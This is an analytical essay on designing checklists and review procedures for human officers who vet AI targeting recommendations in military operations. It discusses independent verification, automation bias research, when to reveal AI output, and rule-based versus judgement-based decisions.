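| Identity of the target | Has someone established positive identification? | Can we distinguish it as a lawful target on verification independent of the AI? |
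| Civilians nearby | Who and what is within range of the weapon's effects? | No item |
| Less harmful options | Would another weapon or method do the job? | No item |
| Expected casualties | How many do we expect? | No item |
| Proportionality | Is the harm excessive for the advantage? | Does the proportionality assessment hold against the collateral damage estimate? |
| Authority | Must a higher command decide? | Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects? |
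| Origin of the recommendation | No item | Where does the data come from, and which warning flags apply? |
| Remaining doubt | No item | What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? |

The gaps in the right-hand column mean the script cannot replace the American questions. The script's proportionality item relies on a finished collateral damage estimate, so somebody must already have considered the civilians nearby, the alternatives and the likely casualties.

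Requiring verification independent of the AI fixes the weakness in the 2015 wording, but "independent" can still be read too loosely. In the article's scenario, the commander might count the ally's 16 hours of observation as independent. If the ally's model used those same observations to recommend the target, they don't confirm the recommendation. A stricter version would exclude any evidence that the model used or that depends on its output.

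The provenance question comes with three flags, for recommendations from an ally, recently updated models, and unverified training data. The flags are useful only if someone upstream sets them reliably. In a coalition that depends on one ally's software, the first flag would appear on almost every recommendation, and officers would probably stop noticing it.

Asking whose rules apply guards against errors in legal classification. An ally's software may reflect the ally's view of who counts as a member of an armed group and how much civilian harm is tolerable. For strikes in Afghanistan, the Joint Staff briefing tied the rules of engagement to the aircraft's nationality. That rule still determines which orders bind an Australian crew, but applying it does not show whether a partner's software picked the target using the partner's definitions.

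The final question, about ten more seconds, is the only one in either set whose answer could reveal a problem its author did not foresee. A commander might answer, "I'd ask whether children use that courtyard." Given the duty to take feasible precautions, the obvious next question is whether the strike can wait until someone finds out. The script doesn't include that follow-up, and a unit that adopts the script should add it.

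The article makes four other proposals for units to try:

- **Call-and-response.** An operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and any flag on its data. The commander acknowledges each element by name before authorising the strike.
- **Bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if the data behind the model is of unknown origin or came from a partner, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must document and when they must hold a review afterwards.
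- **Second pair of eyes.** A second officer must approve an AI-recommended strike if the expected civilian harm is above a set level or if a partner supplied the recommendation.
- **After-action record.** The unit records the model, its confidence score, the verification and any flags, and higher headquarters combine these records to look for patterns.

Of these, the second officer seems most likely to change a decision, provided he or she looks at different evidence. The call-and-response ensures the commander has heard the score, but a person can repeat "point nine four" correctly without knowing what it measures.

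The author also wants Australia's defence department to publish a grid of standards that combines five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI. The article leaves all 45 cells for the department to fill. The idea is still useful to a designer, because an analyst who develops a target over a month needs different questions from an officer who must decide within minutes.

### Choices behind each item

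Three of the script's five questions can be answered with just "yes." That works for facts that can be checked against a record, such as whether a location is on the no-strike list. It works poorly for asking whether evidence is independent, because the log shows the same "yes" whether or not the commander had a second source in mind. Adding "from what source?" takes a few seconds and gives someone else a claim to check.

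Both sets have five questions, few enough to remember and to speak over a radio. This matters in the field, where an observer or an aircrew may have to estimate civilian harm by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the process and want someone to document it for later review. The American list can be so short partly because its full version relies on trained people. Analysts qualify through a five-day course of about 40 hours, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) syllabus. The five questions would be less effective if used by someone without that training.

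To keep the list short, a designer can include only items whose answers can differ from one recommendation to the next and that the reviewer can find out. The age of the newest image meets both conditions. The quality of the training data usually meets neither, so the people who test the system should deal with it before anyone uses the software, and the reviewer should see at most a flag.

Each answer also needs a consequence. The first American question is a gate question, since the estimate stops without positive identification. Under the second half of the fifth, the decision goes to someone more senior. The Cove's article does not specify what follows a "no" to any of its questions. A commander would presumably hold back without independent verification, but that presumption is easier to argue with under pressure than a written rule would be.

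Gates should be few, because officers who meet one at every step will look for ways around them. The Joint Chiefs do not want anyone to use their own methodology as the only reason for delaying fire on a lawful military target.

Reviewers also need to know what to do when they cannot answer a question. The Joint Staff's slides list buildings of unknown function as a category of no-strike object. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise told analysts to treat human shields as protected when their status was unclear. If a form has boxes only for yes and no, by contrast, an unsure reviewer will be tempted to pick whichever answer lets the work continue.

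The wording should also make clear who answers. The question about casualties uses "I" in the 2009 edition but had changed to "we" by 2015, which describes staff work more accurately but makes it harder to establish later who made the estimate. In the Australian script, a legal officer asks and the commander "acknowledges" rather than answers. The lawyer is probably best placed to interpret the rules of engagement, while the intelligence staff are more likely to know where the data came from. An aid can name the role that must answer each item and record who held that role that day.

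Finally, an item can specify the evidence a reviewer needs to answer it. The 2009 limit on the age of imagery is a good model because a reviewer can check an image's date against it. The Joint Chiefs also require analysts to tell the commander the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the measures they propose to reduce harm. A designer could extend that requirement to AI output by asking what the confidence score measures and how often recommendations with that score have been wrong.

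### Rewriting "Is the target valid?"

"Is the target valid?" is a weak checklist question because "valid" can mean several things. In the Joint Staff's slides, validation covers the commander's objectives as well as the law of war and the rules of engagement. An officer who answers yes may mean that the target is lawful, that it is useful to the campaign, or that it is already on a validated list. Someone who reads the log later can't tell which the officer meant.

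A first repair might be "Does the evidence show that this building has a military use?" This settles the meaning, but the system's label could still count as evidence and so could a picture from last year. A testable version has to rule out both:

> What evidence from the past seven days, apart from the system's output and anything based on it, shows that the enemy is using this building for military purposes? Name each source, its date and the person who assessed it. If there is no such evidence, send the recommendation back.

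The seven-day period is an example. A commander should choose the period according to how quickly buildings in the area change hands. The question is testable because a colleague can open the named source, check its date and ask the assessor what he or she saw. Two officers with the same file should also usually agree on whether it answers the question.

Suppose both satellite images of the compound were taken this morning and show a truck in the yard, and a linguist marked the intercepted call as suspicious only after the software had flagged the building. The call doesn't count, because its marking depends on the system's output. The truck might count if an analyst who had not seen the software's label judged that men were unloading munitions from it. If no analyst has done so, the officer has nothing to write and must send the recommendation back, whereas the original wording would have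 let the officer answer "yes" in a second.

The rewritten item is narrower than the old one. It does not cover the no-strike list, the commander's objectives or the expected harm to civilians, so each needs its own item. It also suits buildings that become targets through their use. For a tank, which is military by nature, the designer would ask how the reviewer knows the object is a tank and not a decoy or a tractor.

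### Questions about the system as a whole

Developers and buyers use many of the published checklists for military AI to decide whether a system is fit to build or deploy, long before an officer sees a particular recommendation.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has such a toolkit in the second part of JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. That part is not public, according to *JSP 936*, a resource page for defence developers, but other documents describe it. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record a first stage in which a project team assesses benefits and ethical risks using a five-question template, sheets of questions based on the ministry's ethical principles, and a library of example uses. Unlike the five basic questions, the template's questions are What, Why, Who, Where and How, and the team answers them about a product.

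In *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a ministry training card about an AI that advises commanders, the project team imagines a strike in which flawed data on civilian movements leads to excessive casualties. The card then suggests that developers make the system highlight uncertainty, offer alternative courses of action and demand further validation where the risk to civilians is high. Another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, has teams consider a system's misuse and also the likely effect of not using it, which a review of single recommendations would never bring up.

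The American research organisation CNA wrote its questions to cover a wide range of risks. *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes 565 questions for developers and commanders, each based on a risk already identified by someone, including groups that oppose military autonomy. For example, the questions ask whether the system can recognise symbols such as the Red Cross and whether testers tried to provoke it into inappropriate behaviour. If an answer indicates higher risk, the decision-maker must find an alternative, reduce the risk or consider taking responsibility for it. At a minute per question, the list would take more than nine hours, so it is reasonable to use before deploying a system but impossible to complete before each strike.

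*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, combines a short form with a long one for a project to build a drone that helps medics sort battlefield casualties. The short form is a table of eight headings, such as responsibility and reliability, which developers mark as yes, partial, no or not applicable. Each heading has a detailed section in the long form that they must work through in writing. The table gives a quick view of progress, but a "yes" shows only that the team has completed the section, so an outsider still has to read the long form to learn whether the team found anything wrong.

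Civilian agencies use similar screens. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions* are seven questions for an agency to answer before it commits resources to an AI system. The answers are not scored, and a single yes can lead to stricter controls.

These earlier answers should shape the reviewers' questions. If a system cannot recognise a red cross, for example, the reviewer needs an item on checking the original image for one. Lee and colleagues also have developers record false positives and false negatives. A targeting team that kept such records could calculate the share of flags that were wrong and show it to reviewers.

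The answers can also go out of date when engineers change the software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. An article in The Cove proposes that Australia repeat this review whenever the model behind a decision support system is updated, retrained or replaced. Scholars still debate whether such systems require an Article 36 review.

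The date on the form is a good first check of whether a review is real. A questionnaire that developers completed last year may be evidence that they tested the software well, but not that anyone checked today's target.

### The values that questions leave out

Some critics doubt that better questions lead to better decisions. Just Security's *Rephrasing the “Ethical Checklist”*, an essay by a scholar of military ethics, responds to Peter Mulrean and William Hawk's proposal for an eight-question checklist on American foreign policy. It mainly argues that such questions presuppose values, including an unstated ranking of whose interests come first. An official could answer the checklist's question "What rights, if any, apply?" by saying that foreign civilians have none in an emergency, and then call the result ethical. The author also worries that a checklist makes a decision to kill feel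 easy when it should be hard.

The essay's example is an American drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. On a generous reading, officials were trying to protect both their own troops and the Afghan civilians at the airport. A list of questions could have prompted them to consider people near the target, but they would still have had to decide how much risk those people should bear for the sake of others.

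The objection applies most directly to the fifth American question. Two officers may agree that a strike would destroy a rocket store and probably kill six civilians, but disagree about whether that harm is excessive without either having misread a fact. The objection applies much less to items on identification, the source of the data or the age of an image, where the reviewer mostly needs facts. Those items address misidentification, which the Joint Chiefs name as the main cause of collateral damage.

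The essay partly answers this by rewriting the questions instead of abandoning them. The new versions cover which parties will gain, which will suffer, to whom the decision-maker owes a duty, and for whom the action does not reflect care. A targeting aid could include a similar question, such as "Who would bear the harm, who would be safer, and why is the advantage worth it?" An officer can still give a callous answer, but it will be on record for a commander or lawyer to challenge.

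Commanders can also settle some value judgements in advance. The casualty cut-off value did this with a number, which was crude but did not depend on the mood of the officer on duty. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without something like it there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable civilian harm. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous.

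Other judgements depend on the officer who makes them. BYU Magazine's *Battlefield Ethics* describes an ethics guide that two business professors at Brigham Young University completed for American special operators in 2020, based on operators' accounts of their dilemmas. It gives the example of a sniper who sees a child holding a gun as the sniper's unit is about to come round the corner. George Youstra, the chaplain who sought the professors' help, wanted soldiers to be able to "actually think through a decision". He reports that the guide and its training sessions were well received, but that does not show whether attendees have since made better decisions.

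## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation

The rewritten question about the walled compound asks for evidence "apart from the system's output". An officer who has just read "weapons storage, 87 per cent" will struggle to answer it with an open mind. Someone who expects munitions will take a truck in the yard for a munitions delivery, when it would otherwise look like any other delivery. The designer therefore has to decide when to show the label, as well as what to ask on the form.

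Timing also affects how useful the human check is. As the earlier calculation showed, a second check helps only to the extent that its evidence is independent of the machine's. A reviewer who interprets new evidence in light of the machine's answer loses some of that independence.

### Three orders of work

The simplest order is to show the recommendation first. The officer opens the file, sees the label and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. This takes the least time, and the software can flag something a tired person would overlook, such as a small figure at the edge of an image. The danger is automation bias. The officer may accept a wrong label or check only what the software has flagged.

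A designer can ask the officer to make a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The officer studies the images and the intercepted call without the AI's label and records a conclusion, such as "probably a store, but I'm not sure". This guards against automation bias because the officer can compare the recommendation with their own view. However, it takes more time on every file, including the many where the recommendation matches the officer's conclusion. The officer may also defend their first answer and dismiss a sound recommendation or a correct warning that children use the courtyard.

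Under the third order, the system withholds the recommendation until the officer has answered a few key questions, such as how old the newest image is, what is in the yard, who assessed the call, and whether that person had seen the label. It does not ask for a verdict. This protects the officer's reading of the facts without committing them to a conclusion. Much of the work falls on engineers, who have to remove the outline around the building, the label, the confidence figure and every summary that repeats them.

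Hiding the label is never quite enough, because an officer who knows that the software chose every file in the queue can guess what it recommended. A unit could make that guess less reliable by mixing in some compounds that the software did not flag, but reviewers would then spend part of the day on buildings that nobody proposes to attack.

### A checklist that the computer filled in

A decision aid can reveal the recommendation too early even when the label is hidden. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave flight crews an engine emergency in a NASA simulator. Some crews used a paper checklist. Others used an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state and suggested shutting down engine 1 because of fire damage. The ordinary engine instruments showed that engine 2 was in worse condition.

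French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, report that three quarters of the crews with a computer-filled checklist mistakenly shut down engine 1, compared with one quarter of those with a paper checklist. Cockpit recordings showed that crews with the electronic version discussed much less information before they acted. The study was small, and the paper crews' mistakes show that the emergency was confusing even without a computer. All the crews could read the instruments themselves, but the electronic checklist seems to have led crews to assume that someone had already done so.

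A targeting form can have the same effect if it opens with "positive identification: established" and "civilians: none detected" already filled in. The officer then confirms the AI's answers on a form meant to test them. If the recommendation and the form both draw on the same outdated database, they will agree even where the data is wrong.

Software can safely fill in a satellite image's capture time if it reads the time from the image file. It can also check a location against the no-strike list, but when it finds no match, the form should show "no match, list updated 3 October" rather than "clear", because a missing entry is only weak evidence that the location is clear. Items meant to test the recommendation should start blank.

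French and Lindsay report that in a later flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of certain problems, while those with an aid that failed to announce the same problems noticed 59 per cent. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and a commission error when a person follows a wrong instruction, as the NASA crews did. An officer makes an omission error if the software lists no people in the courtyard and the officer doesn't look for any.

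Skitka's participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were not, yet they often trusted the aid. An on-screen warning that AI output may contain errors is therefore unlikely to replace a careful choice of when the reviewer sees the recommendation.

### Experiments with military personnel and cadets

Most of the fear about automation bias in targeting is based on civilian research of this kind and on press reports. In three recent projects that tested military participants directly, the participants deferred to the machine less than feared.

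The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a close replica of a targeting decision support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where collateral damage would be high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

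This comparison is similar to the earlier test of imagining the same proposal from a human analyst, and many participants apparently would have decided differently. But comparing two sources can't show whether a reviewer approves too many proposals from both. Suppose officers approve 90 out of 100 bad proposals from human analysts and 80 out of 100 from software. The comparison would show aversion to the software, even though 80 of the software's bad strikes would still go ahead.

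According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show on screen what lies behind a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, describes the addition as three points of source data. If that is right, participants received material they could examine, not just an AI-generated explanation, and a designer can show such material before the label. However, people who approve AI proposals as readily as human ones have not necessarily become better at rejecting bad ones. The same reader notes that approval was also higher among participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary, an effect that changing the order of the screens will not correct.

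*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made their own judgement before seeing advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had ten or seven seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The cadets were also told whether its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

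The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer for themselves.

| Result for AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
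| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 per cent figure is low partly because it covers all trials, and half of them had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, a cadet had about a one in 12 chance of following it, according to the statistical model (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent). The public's chance was more than twice as high. After adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a member of the public.

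Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the counts raise a doubt about this. The cadets faced 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. That almost exactly matches the number of trials analysed, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right, received advice that matched and kept that answer did not reject any advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so this must have happened often. The figure of 44 per cent therefore cannot show how often cadets refused right advice that contradicted them. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

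Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested, but whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Testing had no such effect on the public. This suggests that a short, honest statement about testing can help a trained reviewer more than a general warning about AI. Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it because the cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was 52 per cent, close to what guessing between two options would achieve.

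*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which labels appeared on the screen while participants were still deciding. Eighty-one cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote weapon. A stranger appeared holding a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind image-recognition software produces, some had incorrect ones, and some had none.

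The first 54 cadets saw clear video. They decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 per cent without labels and 75.9 per cent with incorrect labels. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. These cadets decided correctly in 69.4 per cent of clips with correct labels, 66.7 per cent without labels and 72.2 per cent with incorrect labels. None of the differences between the label conditions was statistically significant in the researchers' models.

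With only 27 participants, the lack of a significant result does not establish that labels have no effect. When the blurred video showed a person in military clothing holding a rifle, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. Even this gap was not statistically significant.

Accurate AI labels could have helped the cadets a lot. In clear video, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 per cent when the same person held a camera. Holding fire was correct in the second case, so by this estimate most cadets would have shot someone who posed no threat. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. They also describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate. The study shows that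 soldiers do not blindly follow AI, but also that ignoring it in these clips could have led to deaths.

### Why the experiments and the fear can both be right

The three projects tested specific tasks, and several of the test conditions make automation bias less likely than it would be in a targeting cell.

The AI's advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, as were the labels in the Australian clips. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the Australian cadets were told beforehand that labels could be inaccurate. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Users of a fielded system that is right nine times in ten would have far fewer reasons to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make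 more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. So as a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers may need more protection against deferring to it.

The task also matters. A cadet can compare a wing tip with a drawing or see whether somebody is holding a rifle. A reviewer cannot tell from a satellite image whether a man on a list belongs to an armed group, since that conclusion may rest on months of phone records. When reviewers cannot check the answer by looking, they have less evidence of their own to compare with the machine's recommendation. The Australian results offer some hint of this. With clear video, cadets said in about half of their responses to correct labels that the labels had not affected their decision. That share fell when the video was blurred, although the labels still made no measurable difference to accuracy.

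High stakes may push people in the other direction. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on software when many civilians might die. But they may also have been careful because researchers were watching and they had only a scenario to deal with. In live operations, a reviewer may face dozens of files and a commander who wants more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* discusses reports of checks that lasted under a minute and attributes them to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets in quantity, and fatigue. An experiment on individual attitudes would not reproduce that pressure or fatigue. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of Lavender's operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

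The West Point study also leaves out omission errors, as the paper acknowledges. Every participant had to classify the aircraft before receiving any advice, so nobody could fail to look because a machine had given no alert. This is a limitation for research on bias, but it also offers some support for having reviewers make their own assessment first. An officer who must search the courtyard before seeing the software's list of people cannot use an empty list as a reason not to search.

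Even famous accidents are hard to classify. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay attribute this to automation bias, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the answer. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. This fits Kahn and colleagues' account better, although misreading a display under stress is not quite the same as distrusting it. A designer who had read only one account could easily design a review to prevent the wrong error.

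### Making people answer before they see advice

A "cognitive forcing" design makes people think before they can accept advice. It can require them to answer first, impose a delay, or hide the advice until they ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test for AI advice. In the study, 199 people recruited online chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to see the suggestion. These requirements, known as cognitive forcing, led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did, but people still accepted some. The designs that reduced this error most were the least liked, and they helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. A unit that chooses its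 screens by officers' preferences could therefore reject the design that best prevents them from accepting wrong recommendations.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo, Karlos Liberal, Miren Arrese and Helena Matute asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Participants saw a supposed AI's opinion either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong opinions reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them first. This is the clearest support for holding a recommendation back until the reviewer has made a judgement, because everyone received the same kind of advice and only its timing changed.

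The drawback appears in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In the compound example, the same habit could lead an officer to reject a false weapons label but also to dismiss a true warning about a family. Recording a provisional answer did not slow the radiologists down, though, so a designer should time the extra step before assuming it is too slow.

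Explanations are not a simple solution. Drawing on Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues argue that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. Explanations that are simplistic, or that demand too much thought, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is compatible with the Israeli result. An explanation may make people more willing to use a machine they distrust, which helps when the machine is right and they would otherwise ignore it. But a fluent paragraph about "patterns consistent with storage activity" gives someone who already trusts the machine too much another reason to approve. Showing that person the original image with its date gives them something to check.

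None of the three military projects compared one order of work with another, so the case for any order in targeting rests on studies of meals, imaginary trials and animal X-rays. The third order has the weakest direct support, because these studies asked people for a provisional answer to the whole problem rather than answers to a few factual questions. It is still a reasonable bet, because if people cling to a verdict once they have given one, asking for facts instead should leave them freer to respond to a correct warning.

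### Choosing an order for deliberate and urgent reviews

For a deliberate review, with hours or days available, a designer should withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has answered the key questions. In the case of the compound, the review could run like this:

1. The officer opens the images, the translated call and their dates, without the label, the outline or the confidence figure.
2. The officer answers the questions about military use and civilian presence, and the system saves those answers so that nobody can later overwrite them.
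3. The screen reveals the recommendation, the evidence the software used, what its score means and how the system performed in tests.
4. The officer compares the two and may revise an answer, but has to name the evidence that justifies the change.

The officer might write "truck in yard, cargo not visible" in the second step and then learn that the software counted the same truck as a sign of munitions. Without that written note, the officer might later remember seeing munitions. The saved answers also help a supervisor measure how well reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones.

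The system should treat warnings about civilians differently from labels that support an attack. If the software detects children after the officer has recorded that the courtyard is empty, the officer should not be able to dismiss the detection by citing that earlier answer. Someone else should check the image, preferably without being told who reported what. A false warning usually causes only a delay, but the children may die if a real one is missed. For the same reason, the system should show the warning as soon as the officer has searched the courtyard, even if the officer has not yet answered the remaining questions.

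In an urgent review the officer will usually have to see the recommendation first, because the alert is what brings them to the screen. The designer can still hold back the confidence figure and the approval button until the officer has answered one question from the live picture, such as "What do you see that shows military use now?" The West Point cadets gave their first answers within ten seconds, so a simple visual judgement need not take long. It is much harder to judge whether a compound has become a weapons store, and an officer who can't tell from the picture has a reason to wait or send the recommendation back. Any warning about civilians should be visible from the start.

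A crew of two can also divide the work so that only one person sees the recommendation. The officer who has read the alert gives the drone operator only the location and says, "Describe what is in the yard." Saying "Confirm the weapons store" would reveal the recommendation to the operator.

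## Turning the answers into a decision

The officer reviewing the walled compound has now answered the questions on the form, and the answers are mixed. The satellite images are recent, but the intercepted call is doubtful and nobody has confirmed the software's label. The form's designer can either set a rule in advance for combining such answers into a result, which is called mechanical combination, or leave the officer to weigh them. Seventy years of research on prediction often favours the fixed rule, but some of the questions a targeting officer must answer are unlike any in that research.

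### One file under three methods

As an invented example, suppose the form has five items: whether the location on file matches the building in the images, how recent the images are, how clearly they show military use, how thoroughly someone has looked for civilians, and whether a source independent of the AI system confirms the military use. The officer scores each item 0, 1 or 2, with 2 as the best answer. A file with at least 7 of the 10 points goes forward to the commander.

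| Answers (independent verification last) | Total only | Total plus gate question | Officer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8, goes forward | Stops | Either |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8, goes forward | Goes forward | Either |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 6, sent back | Sent back | Either |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, but the guards have offered to surrender the store in the morning | 10, goes forward | Goes forward | Either, and the officer can consider the offer |

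The file with four 2s and a 0 goes forward although nobody has independently verified the label. High marks on the other questions have offset the 0, and they shouldn't, because a recent image of the right building does not show that its label is true. A gate question on independent verification would stop the file. If officers weigh the answers without a formula, one may refuse to go on without a second source, while another may find the same images so clear that a second source seems unnecessary.

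This is a common weakness of adding up points. Five items with three possible scores each can produce 243 sets of answers, of which 51 reach the pass mark, and 25 of those include a zero. Raising the pass mark to 9 would keep out every file with a zero, since such a file can score 8 at most. It would also send back a file with three 2s and two 1s, which has no serious gap. A gate sets a minimum for the one item that must not fail without adding a requirement for the others.

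Neither rule can account for the offer of surrender, because no item covers it. The officer might hear of the offer from a liaison officer and hold the file, or might be tired and forget.

### Meehl's case for the fixed rule

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic argument for fixed rules in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks the case over and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or "actuarial" prediction, someone puts the facts into a table or formula based on how earlier cases turned out. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on the selection criteria. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus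 Statistical Prediction*.

Some of the formulas were very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors that might affect whether a paroled prisoner would reoffend, gave each man a 1 or a 0 for each factor, and added them up. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, as Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Burgess tested his formula on men whose outcomes he already knew, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is, but later researchers got similar results with new cases.

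Another study in Meehl's book suggests that people can judge individual factors but go wrong when they combine them into a prediction. Skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex factors from interviews. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted clients' progress reasonably well in a new sample of 47 cases, with a correlation of 0.52. When three of these readers predicted progress from the same interviews by overall impression, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

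The best-known later comparison, William Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. In Recht's summary, mechanical methods were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of the studies, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent, and clinicians were clearly ahead in less than 6 per cent. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 per cent. Their counts varied with the analysis, with clinicians clearly ahead in up to 16 per cent of studies.

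Nearly half the comparisons were therefore close to a tie, so much of the practical case for a formula is that it is cheap and gives the same result every time. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results. Of 48 predictions, 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent showed comparable performance and 10 per cent favoured clinicians. For medical diagnosis, however, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes, from a limited number of studies, that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Rules that missed fewer cases of disease generally also raised more false alarms.

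Unlike most of these formulas, the invented targeting form is mechanical but not actuarial, because nobody derived its points from the results of past cases. *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"* (2020), a paper on child protection in England, calls tools that experts draw up by agreement "consensus" aids. It cites direct comparisons in which these aids predicted less reliably than actuarial ones, and warns that practitioners may not be able to tell the two apart. A total of 8 out of 10 looks like a measurement even if nobody has checked what happens to files that score 8.

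### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost by definition because researchers judge each method by its average success over many cases. If a share *q* of the cases with the same answers turn out positive, then *q* is all a forecaster needs to know about that group. If researchers score a forecast *p* by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 or 0, the average penalty for the group is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and a good table of past cases gives a decent estimate of it.

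The same logic applies to yes-or-no decisions. If 80 of 100 files with identical answers concern genuine targets, a rule that accepts all 100 is right 80 times. An officer who rejects 20 on instinct, but can't tell genuine targets from false ones, will on average reject four false targets and 16 genuine ones, and be right 68 times. If every mistake counts equally, the officer beats the rule only when more than half of the rejected files concern false targets.

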